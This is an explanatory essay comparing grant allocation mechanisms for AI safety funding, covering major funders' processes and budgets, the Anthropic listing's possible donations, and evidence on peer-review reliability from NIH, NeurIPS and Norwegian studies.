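# Which grant allocation mechanisms suit the AI safety field

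## What a grant mechanism has to do for AI safety

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm. The possible harms listed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* include people losing control of highly capable systems, a small group using such systems to seize power, and someone using AI to design a biological weapon. Some people in the field work for AI companies, universities or government institutes. Much of the rest of the field depends on grants, which are gifts of money for a stated purpose, usually from a foundation or a rich individual. Grants pay for think tanks, campaigns, groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the courses and fellowships that bring in newcomers.

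An allocation mechanism is the rule a funder uses to decide who gets grants and how much they get. In AI safety, the default is case-by-case decisions by a few professional grantmakers, who find, assess and recommend grants on a funder's behalf. Funders have tried other mechanisms, in this field or elsewhere. Under peer review, researchers score applications and the scores decide or guide the funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, combines the valuations of several temporary evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and a random draw decides among some or all of the others. In regranting, a donor gives several people their own budgets, and each makes grants without needing the others' agreement. In quadratic funding, many people give small amounts, and a matching pool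 adds more to projects with many donors than to projects with a few large donors.

### From application to payment

A grant can start with an applicant or with the grantmaker. Some funders publish a call and wait for proposals, which may be a fifteen-minute form or a plan of several pages. Grantmakers also look for projects themselves by reading new work and attending conferences, and they sometimes write up a project they would like to see and search for someone to run it.

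The grantmaker next assesses the project, a step that 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes as less numerical than in other branches of philanthropy. The grantmaker asks whether the project would matter if it went well and whether the applicants could carry it out, relying on rules of thumb, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Since applicants may present the facts in their own favour, the grantmaker also calls former colleagues and neutral experts. The funder may then pay for the whole project, one part of it, or a first stage with more to follow if the project reaches agreed milestones. A senior colleague or the donor approves the recommendation, the funder pays, and the two sides stay in touch, sometimes once a year and sometimes every other week.

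### Few people, and much more money

80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on the most important AI risks at "only a few thousand". A narrower estimate of about 1,400 full-time workers comes from a commenter who extrapolated earlier counts. The comment was on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026), a recruiting post by a managing director of the largest funder. A grantmaker replied that the estimate was probably too low because the counts miss company staff and academics. The same commenter assumed there were about fifty full-time grantmakers, and thought the true number was a little higher. These are all rough estimates, but the field is not large by any of them.

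Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, publishes the fullest tally of AI safety funding, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many of its figures are best guesses, and it counts some money twice because one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
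| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Five smaller funders | about $17M | about $53M | 8 |
| Sum | about $566M | about $1.85B | 140 |

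Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The staff column includes people in operations and communications as well as the fifty or so who investigate grants. The table leaves out most government programmes and the AI companies' own safety teams.

According to 80,000 Hours, donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. The sum expected for 2026 is about two hundred times larger. Divided among fifty grantmakers, that is about $37 million each, up from about $11 million each in 2025. Muehlhauser tells applicants that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Coefficient's staff say this reflects a shortage of grantmakers, which others dispute.

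### The Anthropic listing

Much more money may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches the shares that employees donate, in some cases three for one.

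Little of this money can be donated yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and *Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the co-founders may have to wait until the following November. The listing documents describe the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with recipients and timing undecided. Employees who place shares in donor-advised funds, which hold money already committed to charity, face no yearly deadline for passing that money on.

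Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Global health and animal welfare are also popular causes among these donors. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to continue its safety research inside the company and sees the Public Benefit Fund as a means to other kinds of giving, possibly to address AI's effects on jobs. Still, even a small share would change the field. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the leading AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended philanthropy. One per cent of that is $370 million, nearly what Coefficient gave to the field in 2025.

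The source of the money can affect independence, because part of AI safety work is checking AI companies by testing their models, auditing their safety claims and arguing for laws that would bind them. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy and earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits that might do the reviewing. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes worries that donors may prefer groups whose work does not slow the company down, and that the public may stop believing groups that take the money. Both could happen without bad faith, since many donors and reviewers already share friends and a view of the world. Stan (2026), in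 *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, adds that if AI shares fund the scrutiny of AI companies, the budget for that scrutiny falls when the share price does.

Organisations differ in how they handle money from AI companies. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, accepts money from the large AI companies. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient donates its equity in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in to a malaria charity. An allocation mechanism determines whether the shareholder, an adviser or someone more distant picks the recipients, though it cannot change where the money came from.

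### Five tests

These conditions suggest five tests for any mechanism: whether it finds highly successful projects, whether it keeps the field funding varied approaches, how fast it decides, how many evaluator hours it uses per dollar, and how well it resists favouritism and gaming.

A hit is a grant whose result is worth many times its cost. Hits tend to come from high-variance projects, where most of the possible results are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. For example, a $100,000 project to try a new method for detecting deception inside a neural network is high-variance, because the method will probably fail but would be valuable to every AI company if it worked. Spending the same sum on a standard test of a new model has lower variance, because the test will almost certainly produce something useful but modest.

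The typical grant is a poor guide to the value of a portfolio of such projects. Suppose a funder makes ten grants of equal size, and five are worth nothing, four are worth what they cost, and one is worth 96 times its cost. In multiples of the cost of one grant, the total is 100 and the average is 10, but no single grant was worth close to 10, and the median is 0.5. A cautious funder whose ten grants are each worth 2 has no failures and a median four times as high, but its total is 20, a fifth as much.

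Improving ordinary grants therefore matters less than it seems to. If a rule added 1 to the value of each of the nine lesser grants but made the funder 10 per cent less likely to accept the tenth, it would gain 9 and lose an average of 9.6. A short track record is also weak evidence of how good a mechanism is. If each grant has a one in ten chance of being a hit, a batch of ten will contain no hit about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The nine lesser grants in the example average about 0.4, so the same mechanism would look more than twenty times worse after a batch with no hit than after a batch with the hit.

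The argument for bold grants has a limit, because a grant can do more harm than good. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours they regretted grants they now see as harmful, such as advocacy that provoked a political backlash or weak research that discredited a promising approach. If one of the five failures above had done harm worth 50, the portfolio would have lost half its value.

A funder can also claim too much credit for a hit. The credit it deserves depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the project without the grant. If another foundation would have funded the same project a month later, the grant only let it start a month sooner. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, describes the opposite case, in which two researchers leaving a major AI company had other job offers and their new organisation would probably never have existed without quick seed money.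 Estimates like Brewer's are hard to check because nobody can see what would have happened if the funder had said no, and the person judging usually made the grant.

Variety among evaluators matters because every evaluator misses things. Evaluators have correlated judgement when they make the same errors because they share information, training or friends. If three funders each wrongly reject a good project one time in five, and their errors are independent, all three will reject it less than one time in a hundred. If all three rely on the same expert's opinion, they will all reject it one time in five, and the applicant gains nothing by applying to more than one of them.

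AI safety is exposed to this because Coefficient supplied about 72 per cent of the 2025 money in the table, and its expected share for 2026 is still about 54 per cent. The other funders are also less separate than they appear in the list. Moskovitz's money also reaches the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, a newer pooled fund, and one of the evaluators at Lightcone Commons runs the Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient's staff have asked for more funders to correct their blind spots. Transformer replies that this works only if the new donors do not leave their decisions to Coefficient.

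Speed matters because applicants take other jobs while they wait, and because the research questions change with each generation of models, so a proposal can become outdated. Decision times vary widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants, answers applications for its quickest programme in five days on average. Coefficient allows up to three months for its open calls. Schmidt Sciences closed a call on trustworthy AI in mid-May 2026 and had announced no recipients by 1 November.

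The new money makes it more urgent that a grant mechanism use few evaluator hours per dollar. If fifty grantmakers each work 1,800 hours a year and move $1.85 billion, they move about $20,000 an hour. At that rate, a $50,000 grant gets less than two and a half hours of one person's time, from the first email to the last check-in. Small grants therefore take the most evaluator time per dollar. In a 2026 round housed at Manifund, reviewers sorted 581 applications to give $1 million to 33 projects, or about $1,700 for every application received. In July 2026, Coefficient announced a single grant of $160 million. The amount of money available also affects which decision rule works best.

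Whether extra hours improve decisions depends partly on reliability, which is how much two reviewers agree when they score the same applications independently, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. If two reviewers each pick five applications out of ten, they would agree by chance on about five of the ten. If they agree on eight, that is three more than chance out of a possible five, so one common measure puts their reliability at 0.6. A reliability near 0 means that the outcome depends on who happened to read the application. High reliability doesn't prove good judgement, because two reviewers with the same blind spot will agree about a project that neither understands.

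The last test concerns favouritism, where evaluators lean towards friends or people who think like them, and gaming, where applicants write to suit the rule instead of describing the work. 80,000 Hours reports that applicants stretch the truth and flatter, and that some treat a grantmaker's passing remark as a condition of funding. AI adds to the problem by making applications easier to write, and Coefficient now screens out submissions to one of its programmes that appear to be AI-generated. In a field this small, the evaluator who knows an applicant's work best has often shared an office or a funder with them. Barring acquaintances from judging removes the bias but also the best information, and on a narrow topic it may leave nobody competent to decide.

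## Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund: grantmakers who decide case by case

At Coefficient Giving, one staff member, the investigator, usually follows a grant from the first conversation to the last check-in. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. The investigator first talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note for a senior colleague. If the colleague thinks the idea is worth pursuing, a fuller investigation begins. This typically lasts one to three months and takes about twenty hours of the applicant's time. Complex grants take four to six months. The investigator also asks what the applicant would do with a larger or smaller sum.

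The investigator then sends a longer note to a manager and senior leaders, who often decide within two weeks. If they agree, Coefficient recommends the grant to an organisation that holds the money, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. That organisation does its own legal checks, but more than 99.5 per cent of recommended grants go through. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for an American non-profit and 50 for an American university, so a university applicant could expect the money roughly three to five months after the investigation began. The investigator then checks on progress, commonly every six months, and most grantees never have to write a formal report.

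A project therefore needs an investigator who wants to fund it and can convince senior colleagues. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a Coefficient grantmaker, writes in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that a proposal can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on the subject but not at all obvious to the chief executive who approves it. This puts unusual projects at a disadvantage. Some senior staff can direct a small pool of money without the usual approval, which gives them a freedom closer to that of programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency.

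Coefficient's favourite example of a hit in AI safety is MATS, a training programme for researchers. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, first funded it in 2019 with $250,000, when it was a side project of some students linked to Stanford. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that many of the most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all". MATS is a fair example, but Coefficient chose it after the fact, and it doesn't show how many similar grants failed. Critics point to Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI, which one commenter on Muehlhauser's post called "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

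### Applications, renewals and new founders

Some grants begin with an open call. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical research through one such call. Its *Request for Proposals* listed 21 research areas, including experiments on models that fake good behaviour during training and methods for reading a model's internal state. Applicants first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. Staff then invited some to submit a full plan, and aimed to decide on it within about two months. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

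A list like this shapes the field before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Staff starred their favourite topics and set a high bar for three others: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". The higher bar can be defended, since a bad moonshot proposal is easy to write and hard to tell from a good one, but it meant that the most speculative, high-variance proposals faced the strictest test.

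The technical call closed on 15 April 2025, although staff accepted resubmissions until July. It attracted more good work than Coefficient had planned for. Berger reports that the call helped Coefficient more than triple its technical safety giving, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 money went to more than 200 grants. The team changed its approval process for the call to move faster, and other teams are considering something similar.

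Coefficient Giving closed a different call, its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, on 25 January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The call had been meant to stay open indefinitely. Its application form took an hour or less, and Coefficient promised most applicants an answer within a week.

Renewals take less work than new applications. Investigators look mainly at progress since the last grant, and can skip the first stage if the new sum is not much larger. Coefficient also tries to expand its best-performing grantees, and established groups can receive large sums. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, as Stan reports.

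Grants take the most work when staff plan a project that the field lacks and recruit its leader. Muehlhauser calls this "active grantmaking" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. The gaps Muehlhauser lists include technologies for verifying international AI treaties, software that would keep an AI company's entire development process inside secure computing hardware, and policy groups in countries that funders have neglected. Coefficient Giving has since supplemented this private search with a public appeal, *Project Tailwind*, which was online by September 2026 and invites founders to take on problems that no one is responsible for.

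Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Berger thinks it is worthwhile in the long run because new organisations can grow and absorb more money. In March 2026 he warned that focusing on recruitment might keep AI giving from rising dramatically that year. By May, Muehlhauser expected about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures alone in 2026.

Active grantmaking can add work that no applicant would have proposed, but the funder decides which gaps matter. Berger warns against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors" in the funder's own plan. A rival fund argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) that a search starting from the funder's ideas works well for projects someone already has in mind, while an open form brings in projects that nobody thought to request. Coefficient gave up some of these unexpected proposals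 when it closed its governance call.

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) criticizes both methods. An ordinary applicant has to know what the field needs and be able to run the project, and few people can do both. When the grantmaker supplies the idea, it rarely looks beyond its own network for someone to carry it out, and staff may persuade someone to apply and then reject them. Kim proposes that funders publish detailed project plans and let people compete to carry them out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes, whether or not the writer wants to lead the project. Kim's approach would shorten the assessment of each applicant, but it would give even more influence to whoever writes the plans. The field would keep funding a variety of approaches only if several groups wrote plans.

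### Does money sit idle for want of grantmakers?

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser argues that for each grantmaker Coefficient doesn't hire, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. Hazell supports this from experience, having regularly seen proposals that plausibly deserved funding turned down or left waiting because no one had time to assess them. Both were recruiting grantmakers when they wrote.

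Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim puzzling. He named five organisations that could use another $10 million well: the research groups METR, Apollo and Palisade, the training programme MATS, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators serve for a month or two and move millions of dollars to such groups because the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

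Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient admires might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other funders' money is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but not as well as Coefficient's other options.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
- Its renewal is waiting in the queue.

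New staff would help with the last two reasons, but not with a group's wish for other donors. The second reason is a judgement about value that Coefficient would presumably make however many staff it had. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that almost all of Alexander's five had received Coefficient money, most of them within the past year.

Muehlhauser replied that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators had backed some groups about which Coefficient had discouraging information, and he wondered whether they would have decided the same way with more time. Months of investigation are worth the delay only if they change enough decisions, and neither side gave a figure for how often they do. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the other fund which of the four reasons applied to which applicant. This would take little effort and give both funders better information,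 but it would also make their judgements less independent.

Marcus Abramovitch used rough estimates of 1,400 people working in the field and fifty grantmakers to calculate that there are 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of average size. Many of those workers are at companies or in government and need no grant. He also thought renewing a grant to a group like MATS or Redwood should take little more than reading its plans and signing off.

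A Coefficient grantmaker who posts as "cb" answered that the better comparison is with the people who could work in the field if someone paid them. In cb's view, renewals take time because grantmakers also advise on strategy and help with important hires. Abramovitch was unconvinced, arguing that this pool might include nearly everyone and that a surplus of money could equally mean that some grantmakers should leave and run projects.

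Both sides have a point, because the money expected for 2026 is out of proportion to the present field. Spread over 1,400 workers, $1.85 billion comes to about $1.3 million each, and it would still be more than $400,000 each if the true number were three times as high. Funders can't sensibly spend that much on the people already there, so they have to bring in new people or pay for something other than labour, such as computing power. Abramovitch's ratio is a good reason to doubt that existing organisations need more grantmakers, but it is weak evidence of how many it takes to start new ones.

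Muehlhauser expected most of the governance team's new staff time to go into strategy and recruiting founders, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications. The central question is therefore whether active grantmaking succeeds, as the commenter Aaron Scher argued in July. Scher thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would help only if they could create good projects, and asked for evidence that they could. There is little public evidence. Muehlhauser reports strong success, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe.

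A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Hazell replied that, as far as an insider could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

Muehlhauser had extended the deadline for lack of applications, but more than 1,500 people eventually applied for the jobs, according to a rejection email that one of them posted in the thread. A large pool of applicants may still contain few suitable people, so several commenters went too far in concluding that the shortage was imaginary. Coefficient is short of people who meet its own standard for trusting someone with the money. Muehlhauser explained that it keeps this standard high partly because managers have little time to train and supervise new staff.

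That standard also affects how similar the evaluators are. Muehlhauser noted that Coefficient had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university, and a commenter replied that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff belong to, or have close personal ties with, the communities its grants support. Peter Slattery suggested recruiting more widely by letting many people make small grants, then promoting those who choose well. This would test their judgement on real decisions, though for high-variance work it might take years to tell who had chosen well.

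### Judgement without a scoring sheet

Coefficient assesses applications "holistically". Its governance call listed six considerations without assigning them weights: the applicant's theory of how the project would reduce risk, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong, cost-effectiveness and scale.

In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group, which closed after several funders turned it down, criticised this way of deciding. The critic said that large AI safety funders don't use scoring rubrics, which are written lists of criteria with the points available for each and what earns them. The critic also said that almost none of the funders' staff had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. Most came from research, the critic argued, and without a rubric to check them they favoured research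 over political campaigning. The critic had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where federal law required published scores.

The critic had an obvious grievance, but the description was largely accurate. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, did score applications. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add their own scores, and a grant passed if the average cleared a threshold. But each score was an overall impression, with no separate criteria.

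Grantmakers answered that if funders scored an advocacy group on its meetings with congressional staff, the group might arrange hundreds of pointless meetings. They also argued that estimates of how much risk a grant removes are so uncertain that a qualitative best guess may be as good. The Long-Term Future Fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles, they added, and a common scoring sheet would have reduced those differences. The critic replied that a rubric can also award points for the quality of meetings, and that evaluators should be free to overrule the total if they explain why in writing.

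The results of AI safety grants are harder to measure than those of homelessness services. An inspector can count a shelter's beds within the year but not the disasters that a policy paper prevented, so many of the points on an AI safety rubric would rest on the guesses that grantmakers already make. A rubric with room for exceptions would still help, because it would make a general preference for research over campaigning visible and let applicants know what funders wanted.

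Prizes and advance purchase commitments need less judgement beforehand, because the funder specifies a result and pays whoever delivers it. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight, and in 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines that met their standard. Supporters propose similar schemes for AI safety, such as guaranteed payments for auditing tools that meet a published specification, but these are suitable only when someone can define success in advance and check it.

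### Small grants from part-time managers

In its governance call, Coefficient preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and sent smaller projects to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, specialised in these smaller projects. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donation funds now run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and relied largely on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations.

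The Long-Term Future Fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each, in the sixteen months from January 2022 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The median response time was 29 days. The fund's managers accepted 37 per cent of all applications and half of those that passed an initial screening. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. When funding became scarcer at the end of 2022, the managers raised their bar. By their own ratings, 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year would have fallen below the new bar.

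The managers published their reasons for some grants, a rare record of how an individual grantmaker treats work he doubts. Oliver Habryka recommended $220,000 for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner despite disagreeing strongly with the direction of most of Turner's research. Turner had repeatedly produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that proved him partly wrong. Habryka would have had to mark Turner down on a scoring sheet that gave points for a sound research direction.

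Habryka knew much less about another grant, $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical research. He had engaged relatively little with the work and found nobody who could explain it simply, so he relied on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. Generalists probably can't avoid this, but it is one source of correlated judgement. The fund also had ties to the largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which supplied about 45 per cent of its money in 2022 and employed its chair, Asya Bergal.

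By August 2026 the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and its managers decided to close it. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other grantmakers had entered the field and that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics also carried legal and reputational risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Parikh had begun to choose grants with that in mind. The risky grants were often the ones Parikh most wanted to make. An evaluator's freedom to back unusual projects is worth less if the organisation that pays can't easily fund them.

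Parikh also doubted the diagnosis behind Muehlhauser's appeal, that a shortage of evaluator hours was the main obstacle to spending billions well. In Parikh's view, the ability to notice and act on important ideas that others underrate was scarcer. Full-time grantmakers develop that ability slowly because they spend little time building organisations or doing technical work. But part-time managers' main jobs can draw them away, as happened here.

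The managers planned to give out three-quarters of the roughly $3.7 million remaining themselves, largely through Lightcone Commons, which combines evaluators' choices with the S-process. The last quarter went to the new Transformative AI Fund, which, by contrast, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The fund accepts applications at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000, arguing that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. Lundin's team expects an occasional very successful grant to make up for the rest. The fund has not yet promised a reply time, but plans to publish its first figures on speed before the end of 2026.

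## The NIH experiment: do reviewers agree about the same applications?

Most public research funders use peer review, whereas Coefficient has one investigator find a project and argue for it. Peer review is appealing for AI safety because it would spread the work beyond the fifty or so grantmakers, and applicants would no longer need to find the one investigator who likes their idea. But it helps only if a score depends more on the application than on who reads it.

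The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's funder of medical research, spends more than 80 per cent of its budget on peer-reviewed grants. It keeps its review meetings confidential, so a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison staged its own, described in *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017). The team recruited scientists who had won NIH cancer grants, paid them $500 each and divided them into four panels of eight to twelve people. Three panels met in person and one met by video. They reviewed 25 real applications for the NIH's standard research grant, with all names changed. The NIH had funded sixteen of these at the first attempt. The other nine were early versions that the NIH had rejected, then funded after revision.

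Before the panel met, each reviewer wrote critiques of six applications, listing their strengths and weaknesses, and scored each one from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Most reviewers who later filled in a questionnaire rated the meeting as very similar or identical to a real one.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, then compared the critiques and scores that 43 reviewers had written before any discussion. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If every reviewer gives application A a 2 and application B a 5, the correlation is 1. If the scores for each application are spread as widely as the scores for the whole pile, knowing the application doesn't help predict the score, and the correlation is 0.

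The estimated agreement between reviewers was 0, based on 83 scores, about two from each reviewer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that ran up to 0.14. The reviewers didn't agree in their written critiques either. Each reviewer was consistent, as Pier explains in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, but they differed on how bad a score three weaknesses deserved. A scoring sheet like the one the Washington critic wanted from AI safety funders could fix that difference. It would do less about reviewers who see different weaknesses in the same plan.

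Discussing the applications did not improve agreement between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides for an NIH council, reported agreement on a similar scale. Agreement between individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The recordings suggest this happened because panel members often told each other what a given score ought to mean, and each panel settled on its own answer. With only four panels, this explanation is tentative, but a Finnish experiment also found that discussion did not make scores more reliable. A funder should therefore not take a unanimous committee as evidence that another committee would have chosen the same projects.

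### Strong applications are hard to tell apart

The main limit of the experiment is that all 25 applications were good enough that the NIH eventually funded them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, put them in roughly the top 18 per cent. The intraclass correlation depends on how much the applications differ as well as how much the reviewers disagree. If the applications are nearly equal in quality, the correlation falls towards 0, even if the same reviewers would easily spot a bad application.

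Erosheva and colleagues measured reviewer agreement on a random sample of 2,076 applications submitted to the NIH between 2014 and 2016, including weak ones. The correlation was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three reviewers, which a common rule of thumb counts as good. A smaller set of 72 applications to another American programme gave almost the same figures. When they kept only the best-scored two-thirds of the NIH applications, the estimate dropped to 0. That drop is partly an artefact of selecting applications by the same scores used to measure agreement. Selecting on average scores narrows the differences between applications' averages without reducing reviewers' disagreement about each application.

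A larger experiment from the same Wisconsin project avoids this problem. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019), 412 scientists scored 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviewers on each. Again, the NIH had eventually funded every project, half of them only after revision. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one reviewer. A single reviewer's true reliability on strong applications is therefore probably a little above zero, and well below the figure for all submitted applications.

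Reviewers in that experiment agreed most about the applicant, possibly because papers and past grants are easy to count. They agreed least about the project's significance. Agreement about the applicant is of limited use in AI safety, where funders hope to find good people before they have a track record.

The figure that applies to an AI safety funder depends on which proposals reach its reviewers. An open form that takes a few minutes to fill in will attract many weak proposals, and reviewers will agree about most of those. Scoring only the full plans that Coefficient invited in its 2025 technical call would have been much more like the task in the Wisconsin experiments.

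### Two committees, the same papers

A funder can measure reviewer agreement by how many decisions would change with different reviewers, rather than by how closely scores match. In 1981 the sociologists Jonathan Cole and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published such a test in *Science*. They sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already judged, about half of them successful. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half.

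The closest comparison to technical AI safety work comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 its organisers sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

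The conference had grown more than fivefold when its organisers repeated the test in 2021, but the result hardly changed. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced 35 per cent disagreement. The committees agreed on the other 77 per cent, but mostly about rejections. Neither accepted 580 of the papers, including 118 withdrawn after the first reviews, and both accepted only 99. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other turned down 50.6 per cent.

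The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special billing, the other picked 25, and only three were on both lists. That is 8 per cent better than chance, compared with 35 per cent for ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that these choices also reflected how widely a paper would appeal, which may be more a matter of taste. Still, a funder looking for hits is trying to make this kind of choice. The Manifund round that funded 33 of 581 applications had an acceptance rate under 6 per cent, closer to the 3 per cent rate for special billing than to the 23 per cent rate for acceptance.

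Some of the disagreement may be impossible to eliminate. When the organisers showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews, the chairs described the paper as a borderline case with no real dispute in 48 per cent of their replies. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers also disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), uses ordinary grant reviews rather than an experiment. It analyses about 89,000 of the 134,991 reviews collected from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer's score was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. For the average score of the three to five reviewers an application typically had, it was 0.50 to 0.65. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and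 Daniel, 2012) found a single-reviewer correlation of 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. These single-reviewer figures fall between the Wisconsin results and the estimate for all NIH applications. They come from several fields and countries, so low agreement between reviewers is not limited to American medicine.

The Norwegian data also weaken the case for two popular remedies, correcting scores for harshness and recruiting specialists. Differences in reviewers' harshness accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so correcting for them would remove little of it. Specialist reviewers disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 per cent of the average disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, or that funders may send them the most complicated applications.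 Reviewers with a duty to read in depth disagreed slightly less, which suggests that funders gain more by paying for more of reviewers' time than by seeking narrower expertise.

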